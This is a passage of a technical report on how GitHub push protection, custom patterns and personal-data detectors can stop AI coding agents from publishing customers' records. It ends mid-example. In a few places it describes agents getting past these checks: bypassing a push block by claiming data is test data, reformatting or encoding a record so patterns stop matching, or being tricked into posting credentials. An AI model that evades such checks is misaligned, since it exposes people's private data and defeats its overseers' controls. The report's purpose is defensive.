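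An organisation can use delegated bypass to restrict who can bypass push protection. Contributors without bypass rights must then send a request, which designated reviewers can approve or deny. GitHub's *Bypass requests for push protection* says that a request expires after seven days and shows the reviewer who tried to push, the repository, the commit, the time and the file. The reviewer would see Keller's name even if Keller didn't know about the push. A company could ask its agents to identify themselves in the comment sent with each request.

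| How the agent pushes | Can it bypass the block? |
|---|---|
| With a developer's login, under the default settings | Yes, by giving a reason |
| With a developer's login, under delegated bypass | Only after approval |
| With an owner's or security manager's login | Yes, even under delegated bypass |
| With an account that the organisation has exempted | There is no block |

According to GitHub's *Delegated bypass for push protection*, owners and security managers always keep their bypass rights. In a small company, the owner of the GitHub organisation may well be a developer who regularly runs agents. That person should give the agents a separate account with fewer rights.

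Delegated bypass doesn't guarantee that a human takes part either, because an organisation can let a GitHub App approve requests automatically. An approval also covers later commits containing the same secret, so permission to use a customer's number in one private test would let an agent put it in other files. A security team may recognise a live key but not know whether account 4471-0923 belongs to a customer, so someone who can check, such as a member of the support team, should review requests involving personal data.

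An agent may also get past the check without a bypass. If it treats the refusal as a formatting problem, it might write the number without its hyphen or encode the whole fixture. Either change could keep the pattern from matching while leaving the data public. The agent's instructions should therefore require it to replace the record with an invented one when GitHub refuses a push.

### Issues, pull requests and comments

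Secret scanning also covers issues, pull requests, discussions and wikis, but it raises an alert only after the text is posted. An alert about a published key is still useful because the owner can revoke it. But if an agent posts a remark about Moen's hospital stay, GitHub may email it to everyone following the thread before anyone reads the alert.

According to older entries in its changelog, GitHub also scans issue titles, descriptions and comments for patterns that an organisation has defined itself. Keller's company could therefore get an alert when an agent posts an account number in the company's tracker, but not for the issue about Moen in the date library's tracker, which belongs to somebody else.

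In November 2026, GitHub began scanning the logs of GitHub Actions, its service for running tests and other automated jobs (GitHub, 2026). Test output can easily contain a customer's record. But GitHub scans the logs only after the job has finished. It offers the feature only to enterprise customers and doesn't apply the custom patterns they have defined. Alerts also remain after someone deletes the log.

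GitHub's *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (2026) introduced a rule that works after a push and stops a pull request from merging until someone has resolved its alerts. The rule can include an organisation's own patterns. It can keep a customer's record out of the main branch of a private repository, although the record stays in the pull request's commits. If the repository is public, anyone can read the record before the rule takes effect.

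The other addition, public monitoring, searches all public content on GitHub for an enterprise's leaked secrets. It connects a leak to an enterprise if the committer is a member or uses an email address on the enterprise's verified domain (GitHub, 2026). The search includes personal accounts, where Glow found most of the repositories with internal screenshots. GitHub's *Public monitoring for secret scanning* describes a search for credentials only. A similar search for an enterprise's customer numbers would be valuable, although it would find them only after publication.

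### GitHub's agents and its MCP server

Since August 2025, the remote version of GitHub's MCP server has scanned everything that an agent sends to a public repository through its tools, including comments, before it appears. GitHub (2025) introduced this partly to stop attackers from tricking agents into publishing credentials. If the scan finds a credential, the server blocks the call and returns an explanation that the agent can use, with a link for bypassing the block. GitHub gives creating an issue as an example of a call that the server can block.

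The result therefore depends on which tool the agent uses. If an agent's bug report contains a key, the MCP server should block the report, whereas the command-line program gh would probably post it, and GitHub would then raise an alert. A company could have its agents post only through the MCP server, but it would also have to remove their access to gh. GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about private repositories. The general page on push protection limits the MCP check to public repositories, while the page about the server includes private ones covered by GitHub Advanced Security.

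According to its announcement, the MCP check "won't stop non-secret data leaks". A company's custom patterns might narrow this gap, because in May GitHub (2026) made the server's secret scanning tools follow existing push protection settings. If the tools also apply custom patterns when an agent posts a comment, the company could stop a customer number before it reached the company's public tracker. GitHub doesn't explicitly confirm that they do, so the company should test this with an invented number.

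Agents can also use the MCP server to scan their changes before they commit. According to GitHub, the user has to switch this tool on, and the findings appear only in the agent's session, not as alerts. The scan is a useful early warning, but an agent may not run it.

GitHub also scans code from Copilot's cloud agent for secrets by default, and the agent tries to fix any problem before it completes the pull request. Copilot can push only to one branch and cannot run `git push` itself. In June 2026, GitHub extended the code checks to other companies' agents that work on GitHub, including Claude and Codex (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). Administrators can turn them off. The checks don't cover Claude Code running on a developer's laptop, where it relies on ordinary push protection.

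### What the default patterns cover

None of GitHub's default secret scanning categories is for personal data. *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 patterns for credentials from particular providers. Ten generic patterns cover items such as private keys and database addresses that contain passwords, and an AI model looks for other passwords.

These patterns still protect people indirectly. Ursem and the intruder at Together AI both reached private data through credentials in public code. Blocking a push that contains a database password can protect everyone whose data is in that database, even though the scanner has no information about them.

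GitHub is also moving beyond matching fixed formats. GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) describes a model that reads the surrounding code to recognise passwords. Its use in push protection is in private preview. GitHub trained the model to find credentials, but reading context would also help detect personal data, since only context can show that "Astrid Solheim" is a patient and not a character in a sample program.

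### A pattern for customer numbers

A custom pattern is a regular expression, which describes a sequence of characters. Users enter the format of the secret in GitHub's form. They can also specify what must come before and after it, and add conditions that the secret must or must not meet. By default, the characters on either side of the secret can't be letters or digits.

Account numbers at Keller's company, such as Moen's 4471-0923, have four digits, a hyphen and four more digits. The simplest pattern is:

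```
Secret format: [0-9]{4}-[0-9]{4}
```

This would match far too much, including the years in a copyright notice. A narrower version requires the word "account" shortly before the number:

```
Secret format: [0-9]{4}-[0-9]{4}
Before secret: [Aa]ccount[^0-9A-Za-z]{1,5}
```

The last part allows one to five spaces or punctuation marks between the word and the number. The two versions would treat some typical lines as follows:

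| Text in a file | Simple pattern | Pattern with "account" |
|---|---|---|
| `export account=4471-0923 rows=1312` | Match | Match |
| `"account": "4471-0923"` | Match | Match |
| `account_id=4471-0923` | Match | Miss |
| `4471-0923,Fjordvet,1312` | Match | Miss |
| `account=44710923` | Miss | Miss |
| `Copyright 2019-2026` | False alarm | Correctly ignored |
| `4242-4242-4242-4242`, a test card number | False alarm | Correctly ignored |
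| `account 1234-5678` in a manual | False alarm | False alarm |

The fourth line comes from a spreadsheet-style file, where the word "account" appears only in the heading. This is a serious miss because such a file could contain records for thousands of customers. The company could add a separate pattern for the heading of its own exports.

It could also reserve numbers that start with 0000 for examples and tests, and add a condition that the secret must not match `^0000`. This would remove the last false alarm and give agents a safe number to use in fixtures.

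A better long-term solution is to give customer numbers a distinctive prefix, as companies often do with the keys they issue so that scanners can find them. If Keller's company issued numbers such as `kinv-4471-0923`, a short pattern would find them in a log, a spreadsheet or a sentence with almost no false alarms. The company would still need the older patterns for existing customers unless it replaced their numbers.

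### A pattern for email addresses

Many email addresses belong in a repository, so this pattern needs exclusions:

```
Secret format:  [A-Za-z0-9._%+-]+@[A-Za-z0-9.-]+\.[A-Za-z]{2,}
Must not match: @example\.(com|org|net)
Must not match: @users\.noreply
Must not match: ^(git|support|security)@
```

The exclusions cover reserved example addresses, GitHub's no-reply addresses and a few addresses that don't belong to one person. A real version should also exclude addresses ending in `.example`, which here stand in for customers' real addresses.

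| Text in a file | Result |
|---|---|
| `user=h.moen@fjordvet.example` | Correct match |
| `test.patient@example.com` | Correctly ignored |
| `git@github.com:keller/invoices.git` | Correctly ignored |
| `Maintainer: Dev Anand <dev@anand.example>` | False alarm, if Anand publishes this address |
| `logo@2x.png`, an image for sharp screens | False alarm |
| `?user=h.moen%40fjordvet.example` | Miss, because web addresses often encode the @ sign |
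| `Halvard Moen did the accounts from hospital` | Miss |

More exclusions would deal with the image and Anand's address. Adding the encoded @ sign to the pattern would make it match the sixth line. But no pattern for email addresses can find the sentence about the hospital, which is more sensitive than the address.

If the company has only a few dozen business customers, it could match their domains instead, starting with `@fjordvet\.example`. This would cause very few false alarms. The pattern would also be a customer list, so the company would need to control who could read it.

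Neither pattern would have stopped Solheim's record, which contained no account number or email address. But the company's own record format is distinctive, and a pattern can use that:

```
Secret format:  [^"]{2,60}
Before secret:  "patient": "
Must not match: ^Test
```

The pattern should match "Astrid Solheim" after the field name `"patient"` and ignore "Test Patient". It can detect a real patient's name without a list of names, as long as everyone follows the rule for naming invented patients. It would still miss the data if an agent copied only the treatment and date of birth.

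### Licences, limits and dry runs

Only repositories that belong to an organisation can use custom patterns, according to GitHub's *Defining custom patterns for secret scanning*. The organisation needs GitHub Team or GitHub Enterprise with Secret Protection, a paid product. A developer's personal repositories therefore can't be checked with custom patterns, even though agents often publish there or work through personal forks.

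The Enterprise Server edition of GitHub's *Custom patterns reference* lists a limit of 500 patterns for each organisation or enterprise and 100 for each repository. Few companies would reach these limits with a handful of identifiers, but those that wrote a separate pattern for each customer would reach them quickly. Custom patterns can use only regular expressions that the Hyperscan library accepts, so a pattern copied from another scanner may need changes.

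Before publishing a pattern, the company can do a dry run, which searches existing repositories without creating alerts and shows up to 1,000 results. An organisation can search all its repositories or choose up to ten. For an enterprise-wide pattern, the limit is ten repositories, and only the person who created the pattern can do the dry run. The company can enable push protection for the pattern only after a successful dry run and publication.

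A dry run shows false alarms but not missed addresses, which don't appear in the results. The company should therefore also prepare a file of invented records in every format its software uses, and check that the pattern finds them all.

### Addresses that are already in the repository

Once the company publishes a pattern, GitHub searches the whole history of every branch and creates an alert for each match. These alerts can reveal old leaks, but they can also weaken push protection, because GitHub doesn't block a secret that already has an alert in the same repository.

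Suppose Moen's email address is in a log that someone committed years ago. Publishing the email pattern creates an alert for the address, and GitHub will probably then let an agent copy it into a new file. This rule makes sense for a key, which the owner should already treat as compromised. But a new copy of the email address may put Moen's name next to a complaint or a diagnosis. The rule does have one benefit for personal data, since it also lets through maintainers' addresses that have been in the licence file for years.

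GitHub also doesn't block a push that contains more than 1,000 secrets with existing alerts. This is unlikely to happen with keys but could easily happen with a customer export.

GitLab's *Document limitation around scanning blobs outside of diffs* describes a different problem. GitLab's push protection reads the whole of each changed file, not just the changed lines, so a developer who corrects a spelling mistake may have a push refused because of a secret elsewhere in the file. A check for email addresses that worked this way would draw attention to old customer data, but it would also interrupt developers who had not added that data.

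### GitGuardian's figures for leaked secrets

There are yearly counts of leaked secrets on GitHub but none of leaked personal data. The best known is *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, which sells secret detection. It reports about 29 million secrets in public commits in 2025 and a 34% rise in newly leaked secrets from the year before. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* gives the total as 28.65 million.

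GitGuardian reports that secrets appeared in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. It also reports that the rate for all AI-assisted code was about twice the baseline over the year.

GitGuardian calls the Claude Code group "co-authored commits", which suggests that it identified these commits by the Co-authored-by trailer that Claude Code adds by default. If so, the group leaves out everyone who switches the trailer off. Those who leave it on may be less experienced, or may use Claude Code for new projects that need many keys. Agents may also make larger commits, which have more places for a key to appear.

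The OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub*, an AI-generated summary, wrongly says the comparison is with human developers. The 1.5% figure covers all public commits, including those made with AI. GitGuardian warns against treating the difference as simply a failure of the tool, because developers still control what they publish.

None of these numbers measures leaks of personal data. GitGuardian searches for credentials, so it would count a commit containing Solheim's whole record as clean if the commit had no credentials in it. There is also no reason to expect the same ratio for personal data. A developer or agent usually leaks a key by writing it into the code to make a program run, whereas an agent may leak a customer's record while testing or explaining a fix. Agents could therefore be twice as likely as average to leak keys without being any more likely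 to leak personal data.

### How personal data differ from secrets

Push protection works best for well-known providers' keys, which usually have all four properties below. Personal data have few of them, though some kinds have more than others.

| | Provider's key | Customer number | Email address | Remark about an illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive format | Usually | If the company chooses one | Yes, but harmless addresses share it | No |
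| Validity test | Often | A search of the customer database | No safe, reliable one | No |
| Issuer to notify | The provider | The company | The mail provider, which can do little | None |
| Revocation | Yes | Partly, by issuing a new number | Only if the person changes address | No |

Detection depends mostly on the data's format. GitHub's push protection blocks only the most identifiable patterns, so that contributors can trust it when it refuses a push. A customer number with a prefix could be identifiable enough to block, but an email address can't.

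A validity test makes alerts easier to handle, because once a provider confirms that a key is live, nobody needs to argue about whether it was a dummy. Keller's company could look up an account number in the same way, but it would have to connect a scanner to its customer database, which GitHub cannot access. The lookup would also confirm only that the customer exists, not whether the disclosure was harmful.

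Notification can limit the damage from a leaked key within minutes. GitHub reports some leaked keys directly to the companies that issued them, and those companies can disable the keys without waiting for the developer. Nobody can disable a customer's record in this way. A new account number would stop the old one from working, but anyone with an old copy could still connect the old number to Moen.

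Many secrets lack these properties too. GitGuardian attributes half of incidents to generic secrets, which aren't tied to a provider, and GitHub offers no validity test for generic patterns or passwords. Revocation also helps only if somebody does it, and GitGuardian found that 64% of the secrets leaked in 2022 still worked. Push protection therefore fits many secrets badly, as well as personal data, although the owner of a password can still change it.

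### Whether to extend push protection anyway

The main argument against extending push protection to personal data is that people may get used to bypassing it if it raises too many false alarms. GitHub warns that blocking commonly found patterns can disrupt contributors' work. If developers allow ten harmless email addresses a day, they may also allow the next live key without looking, so a bad pattern for personal data could weaken the existing protection.

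Preventing a leak of personal data is better than finding it later, because removal is slow and often incomplete. Push protection runs on GitHub's servers, so an agent can't skip it the way it can skip a local hook.

False alarms may also be less of a problem when an agent is pushing, because it can replace a harmless address in a minute, while a person would be annoyed at having to rewrite three commits to remove it. This holds only if the agent fixes the file instead of bypassing the block, so the company should use delegated bypass and give the agent an account without bypass rights.

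The company could reasonably block customer numbers and patient fields in all of its repositories, because a match on either is usually real. It could block email addresses only in public repositories, using a pattern defined for each repository, because an alert after the push would come too late. In private repositories, it could allow the push, raise an alert and block the merge until someone had checked the address.

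The company can then adjust the patterns. GitHub's *Secret scanning* describes a settings page that shows, for each pattern, the number of alerts, the number dismissed as false and how often the block was bypassed. A high bypass rate could mean that the pattern is poor or that agents are choosing "It's used in tests" for real records, so someone has to read a sample of the bypassed files to find out which.

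## Detecting personal data in diffs, messages and comments

GitHub scans an ordinary comment for secrets only after someone has posted it. IssueGuard, a research tool from February 2026, checks an issue report while its author is still writing it. The tool looks for credentials rather than personal data, but its developers have published detailed tests of how well this kind of check works on issue reports.

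### IssueGuard

*IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chrome extension for the issue editors on GitHub and GitLab. When the user stops typing, the extension sends the text to a server, which can run on the user's own computer. The server uses 761 regular expressions to find strings that might be secrets. It passes each one, with a 200-character window of surrounding text, to CodeBERT, a small language model trained on code and ordinary language. CodeBERT separates real secrets from harmless strings such as placeholders and hashes, and the extension highlights the secrets in red. The whole process takes 0.2 seconds on average.

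The training data came from an earlier paper, *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (2024). Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues ran the same 761 expressions on public GitHub issues and labelled the 54,148 matches by hand. They judged 5,881 to be real secrets based on the surrounding text, because trying the keys would have been unethical and possibly illegal. They held out 15% of the matches for testing.

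IssueGuard has an F1 score of 92.7%. The F1 score combines precision (the share of a detector's alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it catches), and is high only if both are high.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| IssueGuard | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| StarPII, a model for finding personal data in code | 93.1% | 85.5% |
| StarCoder, a much larger code model | 88.5% | 89.5% |
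| TruffleHog | 55.4% | 93.9% |
| Gitleaks, another secret scanner | 49.1% | 90.2% |
| The 761 expressions alone | 6.8% | 100% |

The expressions have perfect recall because the dataset contains only strings that they matched. Their precision is harder to explain, because it should be about 11%, the share of real secrets in the data, if every match was flagged as a secret. Ahmed and colleagues read 500 random issue reports to look for secrets that the expressions had missed, and found none.

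That is reassuring for credentials, but the same design would miss much personal data. No regular expression would flag the sentence about Moen's hospital stay, so CodeBERT would never receive it.

IssueGuard's extension also misses most agents, because an agent that posts with gh or through the web API never opens the editor. Rahman and colleagues mention support for the GitHub and GitLab command-line programs, but they don't explain how it works, and their speed measurements and user study cover only the extension. Presumably neither version would check a direct request to the web API. The extension only warns, so an agent controlling a browser could still submit the report.

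In the user study, 50 people each submitted ten issue reports, five with IssueGuard and five without. The researchers had told them to look for secrets, yet 66% missed some when working without the tool. A company that has a person read every draft from an agent should expect that person to miss some too.

### Four detection methods on one example

Suppose Keller's agent is fixing a failed refund. It adds these lines to a test:

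```
+# Copyright 2026 Marta Keller <marta@keller.example>
+CUSTOMER = {"name": "Liv Berg", "email": "liv@bergbakeri.example",
+            "iban": "NO93 8601 1117 947"}
+SNAPSHOT = "snapshots/liv-berg.html"
```

It then explains the fault in a comment on the pull request:

```
The refund failed because the baker in Hamar closed the joint account after her husband died.
```

Keller put her own address in the copyright line on purpose. Everything else is about Liv Berg, a customer. The table shows what to expect from four detection methods.

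| Text | Pattern with checksum | Entity recogniser | Customer list | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keller's address | False alarm | False alarm | Ignores it | Probably ignores it |
| "Liv Berg" | Misses it | Probably finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Berg's email address | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Berg's bank account | Finds it | Probably finds it | Finds it, if listed | Finds it |
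| `liv-berg` in a file name | Misses it | Probably misses it | Finds it, if the software splits words at hyphens | Probably finds it |
| The comment | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Probably finds it |

**Patterns with checksums.** Regular expressions, which GitHub's custom patterns use, work for data with a fixed format, and a checksum can rule out many accidental matches. An IBAN, the international form of a bank account number, includes two check digits. To check an IBAN, software moves the first four characters to the end and replaces each letter with a number, from 10 for A to 35 for Z. Berg's IBAN becomes 86011117947232493, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97, as every valid IBAN does. A random number in the same format passes about one time in 97.

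Stantchev (2026), in *Hardening x402*, tested a filter for the descriptions and web addresses that agents send with online payments. On 2,000 invented examples, pattern matching found every email address, IBAN, card number and US social security number without a false alarm. It found 78% of phone numbers and no names. Real text is less tidy than these examples. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) examines search queries that Google released under an EU law after removing personal details, and reports that well-formed rare email addresses were gone but many malformed ones remained.

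An **entity recogniser** is a model trained on labelled text to mark names, places and similar items. It can find names that were not in its training text, but it depends heavily on grammar and capital letters. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for detecting personal data, combines patterns with such a model. In Stantchev's test, Presidio found only 55% of names, because many appeared inside web addresses in forms like `john-smith`. File names and branch names such as `fix-okafor-refund` pose the same problem. Stantchev suggests splitting such strings at the hyphens before running the recogniser.

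**An organisation's own customer list.** Exact matching finds people whom the company already knows. The company computes a keyed hash of each customer's name, email address and account number, and stores only the hashes. The checker extracts possible matches from the new text, including every pair of neighbouring words, hashes them in the same way and looks them up:

```python
def fingerprint(value, key):
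    value = value.strip().lower()
    return hmac.new(key, value.encode(), "sha256").hexdigest()
```

Matching hashed names against a list finds "Liv Berg" however unusual the name is, and ignores Keller. It misses misspellings and nicknames, because any change to a name produces a different hash. It also misses people who aren't on the list, such as Astrid Solheim, who was a patient of a customer. A common name can cause a false alarm if a contributor shares it with someone on the list.

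If the agent is working from a support ticket, the checker already has a name to look for. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a "known-entity rule" that searches a text for the full name of the person it concerns and each part of that name. For Moen's ticket, the rule would catch both "Halvard Moen" and "Mr Moen" in a draft issue, but not the name of a colleague he mentioned.

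A language model can infer that only one person in a small town may be a baker whose husband has recently died. It could also flag judgements about people, like those in the post about the matplotlib maintainer. But it can't determine from the text alone whether Liv Berg is a real customer or an invented one. A misleading note in the diff, such as "all names here are invented", might also cause it to let the record through.

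A language model is also slow. Yashwant and colleagues use a median of 9.1 seconds per call, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for their patterns. If an outside provider runs the model, the check itself sends Berg's details to another company. But comments are short, and a ten-second delay before posting one rarely matters, so a company could reasonably have a model read all of them.

None of these methods works on a screenshot unless the model accepts images or other software extracts the text first.

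### Why the hashes need a key

If Keller's company used ordinary hashes instead, anyone with the file could recover the email addresses by guessing, as with hashed phone numbers.

Email addresses are easy to guess because most follow a few conventions. Combining 10,000 first names, 100,000 surnames, ten ways of joining them and ten popular email providers gives 100 billion addresses. A modern graphics card can compute around ten billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so it could hash them all in about ten seconds. For a business customer with a known domain, a few thousand guesses might be enough. An attacker could also start from a published list, such as the 5.8 million commit addresses that Santilli extracted from GH Archive.

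Adding a random value to each address before hashing doesn't help if the value is in the same file, because the attacker can add it too. Only a secret key prevents this. In *CIDR*, Savenkov (2026) used a keyed hash for a related purpose when preparing 4,687 company repositories for researchers. The hash gave each author the same pseudonym throughout a project's history, and the team kept the key.

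The key shouldn't be on a developer's laptop, where an agent could read it. A server can hold the key and report only whether a text contains a match. Someone could still submit one address at a time to find out who is a customer, so the company should log requests and limit their number.

### Detectors built for code

BigCode, an open research project that trained language models on public repositories, built the first detectors designed for personal data in code so that it could remove people's details before training. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) used regular expressions to detect email and IP addresses, and left names for later work. On 400 labelled files, precision and recall were above 90% for email addresses and above 80% for IP addresses. Version numbers such as `1.2.3.4` caused many false alarms, so the team ignored addresses made of four single digits unless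 "dns" or "server" appeared nearby.

BigCode's next project added a trained recogniser, StarPII. According to *StarCoder* (2023), 1,399 paid workers labelled personal data in 12,000 files, each with about 50 lines of code. The resulting model found 97% of names with a precision of 86%. It did much worse on usernames, often confusing them with parts of file paths, and the team didn't use it to remove usernames.

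*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes applying the same model to source code, pull requests and issues. The team also replaced the usernames of people who took part in a thread, but left mentions of anyone else. A check on an agent's comments should instead allow participants' usernames and catch mentions of outsiders, who have less reason to expect their names there.

In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, an open model that can run on a laptop, so a company can use it without sending text elsewhere. It marks names, email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, private web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets. It has no category for health or family circumstances, so it would not flag the comment about the baker even if it worked perfectly.

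The next table gives precision first and recall second. The columns come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little.

| Kind of data | StarPII, code | Presidio, payment data | Privacy Filter, no clue | Privacy Filter, clue before the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 98% / 99% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 96% | 98% / 100% |
| Name | 86% / 97% | 89% / 55% | 78% / 89% | 91% / 99% |
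| Phone number | Not covered | 100% / 97% | 92% / 32% | 99% / 92% |
| Account number | Not covered | 100% / 100%, for IBANs | 75% / 80% | 89% / 100% |
| Postal address | Not covered | Not tested | 82% / 21% | 99% / 41% |
| Date, such as a birthday | Not covered | Not tested | 100% / 22% | 100% / 89% |

In OpenAI's test on invented English sentences, Privacy Filter missed about two-thirds of phone numbers that appeared without a clue such as "my home landline number". The result probably matters for code too. In a record, the field name `"phone"` may serve as a clue. In a spreadsheet-style file, the only clue is the column heading, which may be hundreds of lines away, or absent from the diff if the agent only added rows.

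OpenAI's tests of Privacy Filter on real code measured only how well it detects credentials. It found 96.5% of the text belonging to secrets, but a quarter of the text it marked was harmless. OpenAI also warns that the model can mistake hashes, placeholders and sample credentials for secrets, all of which are common in repositories.

### Why names are the hardest

A name has no fixed format or checksum, and many names are also ordinary words. Yashwant and colleagues had to stop their recogniser from treating "jack" in "pallet jack", a piece of warehouse equipment, as a person. In the Google search data, numbers attached to a name seem to have confused the detector. *Anonymous in Name Only* identified dozens of private individuals by combining full names with details such as a birth year or location.

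Published results for detecting names vary widely with the test. Yashwant and colleagues used 100 invented résumés, each listing a referee whose name the software didn't know in advance. Pattern matching missed the referee's name in all 100 résumés, while Presidio and two simpler designs that used the same recogniser found it every time. But the résumés shared one layout and included only five different referees.

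Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, ran a much harder test on 1,067 real US police reports. They counted a report as a failure if even one name remained:

| Method | Reports with at least one name left |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 71.3% |
| Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| GABRIEL, an OpenAI tool, with GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2, the researchers' own tool, with GPT-4.1 | 2.1% |

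Some of these reports are very long, so a detector could find most of the names and still fail. Walia and colleagues also improved bc2's instructions after studying its mistakes on the same reports, so its result is better than it would be on new ones. Even so, bc2 did far better than GABRIEL with an older model, which suggests that detailed instructions for one kind of document help a lot.

General benchmarks are not much help in choosing a detector. OpenAI reports an F1 of 96% for Privacy Filter on one large set of invented texts. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merges ten datasets with 48 kinds of personal data, and no system scored above 14% on it. Presidio scored highest but found nothing for most kinds, probably in part because it doesn't look for many of them. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) is more useful because it varies conditions such as language, format and length in a controlled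 way, so developers can see what makes a detector fail.

There seems to be no published test of these detectors on personal data in agents' commits and comments. Keller's company would have to build its own test from invented records in its usual formats, with both Norwegian and English names. It could then adapt a model to those records. Training Privacy Filter on a tenth of the available examples raised its F1 on a set of legal and medical questions from 55% to 96%.

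### Why rare leaks produce many false alarms

A detector with good test results can still produce mostly false alarms if few pushes contain personal data. In a hypothetical example, people and agents at a company make 10,000 pushes, of which 100 contain real personal data. A detector with 95% recall catches 95 of these leaks and misses five. Its false-alarm rate is the share of the 9,900 clean pushes that trigger an alarm.

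| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | About 10 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 95 | About 1 | 99% |

At a rate of 5%, someone has to examine 590 alarms to find 95 leaks. At two minutes per alarm, that takes almost 20 hours, compared with about three hours at the lowest rate.

A false-alarm rate of 0.01% per push is very hard to achieve, because one push can contain hundreds of strings that might trigger an alarm. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless string in 10,000 and a push adds 500 strings, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%, assuming the errors are independent. A detector that looks nearly perfect on single strings could therefore belong in the first row of the table.

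IssueGuard's results show the same effect with real data. About 11% of the strings in its test set were secrets, but when Ahmed and colleagues tried their method on 1,489 issue reports from 178 repositories, only 30 (2%) contained one. The method caught 26 of them and raised 25 false alarms, so its precision was 51%. The headline F1 of 81.6% for this trial averages the F1 for secrets, 64.2%, with the F1 for harmless text, which is much easier to classify.

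The rarity of secrets explains only part of the drop. IssueGuard's precision and recall on the test set imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%, which would have produced roughly 14 false alarms in the trial. The method also seems to have worked less well on unfamiliar reports.

### How to reduce false alarms

The checker should scan only added lines, whereas GitLab's push protection scans the whole of each changed file. In program code, the checker can often narrow the search to comments and text strings, as Savenkov's software did, because function names and other code seldom identify anyone. Savenkov's software scanned configuration files and documentation in full, and a checker should treat test fixtures the same way.

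Many names and addresses are in a repository on purpose. Of the 5,900 names that BigCode's workers labelled, 3,105 were in licence headers, the copyright notices at the top of source files, and 318 were placeholders. The team had chosen many of the files because they seemed to contain keys or addresses, so the proportions may differ in ordinary code. Still, a detector that flagged every name in those files would have been wrong more often than right. BigCode tried to train its model to recognise these harmless cases, but the model did so poorly that the team gave up. Simple rules based on where the text appears are more dependable:

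| Exempt text | Condition |
|---|---|
| Licence header | The line has the usual form of a copyright notice and names a known contributor |
| Maintainer file, such as AUTHORS or CODEOWNERS | The change adds only a name and contact details |
| GitHub no-reply address | It belongs to someone who works on the project |
| Reserved example address | It ends in `example.com` or another reserved name |

The checker could also collect the names and addresses already published in the project's maintainer files and in the author fields on its public main branch, then ignore them in later pushes. Keller's address in the refund test would no longer trigger an alarm. The checker would still raise an alarm if an agent used a private address that she had never published.

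This comparison shouldn't cover old logs and fixtures, or an agent could freely copy any customer's address already in them. An exemption should also cover only the name or address, so the rest of a comment about Keller's sick leave would still need checking.

If these rules removed 90% of the 495 false alarms in the first row of the table without hiding any leaks, about 50 would remain and precision would rise from 16% to 66%. That is high enough to justify asking a person to review each alarm, but probably not to justify refusing every push that raises one. The company could refuse a push that contains an exact match with its customer list, and send possible names to a reviewer.

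### Why every commit in a push needs a scan

An agent may notice its own mistake and correct it in a later commit. Suppose Keller's agent makes three commits before pushing:

```
a41c9d2  Add refund test          adds Liv Berg's record
77be013  Fix rounding             changes one unrelated line
e90f3b8  Use invented customer    replaces the record
```

The push includes the first commit, which contains Berg's name, email address and bank account. In a public repository, anyone can open that commit from the pull request's page. A checker that compares only the project before and after the push misses this data because it finds only an invented customer. The pull request's list of changed files also looks harmless.

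The checker therefore has to examine each commit separately. This version of the earlier command for checking email addresses also prints the full messages and changed lines:

```
git log HEAD --not --remotes=origin --remerge-diff -U0 \
  --format='%H%n%an <%ae>%n%cn <%ce>%n%B'
```

The `--remerge-diff` option includes text that someone added while combining two branches. `=origin` names the server. Without it, Git would leave out commits that are already on any private server the company has, even if this push is about to make them public. The checker also needs the branch name, which the command doesn't print.

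Scanning every version of every file in a long history can take a lot of computation. Savenkov's team found that running a name recogniser on all the old file versions in its collection would take too much, so it used only patterns and word lists there and accepted that some names might remain. A single push contains much less text. The fastest recogniser that Yashwant and colleagues tested took about 13 milliseconds on a 523-character text. At that speed, scanning a push that adds 50,000 characters across all its commits would take about 1.3 seconds.

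## Checking an agent's text before it is posted

A detector can prevent a leak only if it runs before the text becomes public, but an agent with a GitHub login can usually post a comment without waiting for any check. GitHub Agentic Workflows, launched in February 2026, gives the login to a separate job instead of the agent.

### How GitHub separates writing from posting

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a project's maintainers describe a task in plain language, such as sorting new issues, and turns the description into an automated job for an agent such as Claude, Codex or Copilot. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that the feature left public preview on 28 October and now works in every repository on github.com.

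GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design built on the assumption that an agent will misuse whatever access it has. The agent runs in an isolated container with no passwords or tokens. It can read the repository but can't change it. To post a comment, it calls a tool that only records the request. After the agent finishes, a separate job with write permission checks the recorded requests and carries out those that pass.

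Maintainers choose what the agent may request. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the default limit is one comment per run, and an agent can still open one issue if its maintainers have configured no outputs. Neither the comment nor the issue needs a person's approval unless the maintainers require it.

The separation protects only text that goes through it. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the separation doesn't cover custom jobs or workflows with direct write permission. The separation also doesn't cover an agent running on a developer's laptop, like the one that opened the Wokwi issue.

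### One comment, stage by stage

Suppose Keller's company publishes its export program as a public project and uses an agentic workflow to answer issues there. It has also connected the agent to its support tickets. A user called dana-p reports that the export fails on December dates. The agent finds Moen's ticket and requests this comment, with the last two lines formatted as a code block:

```
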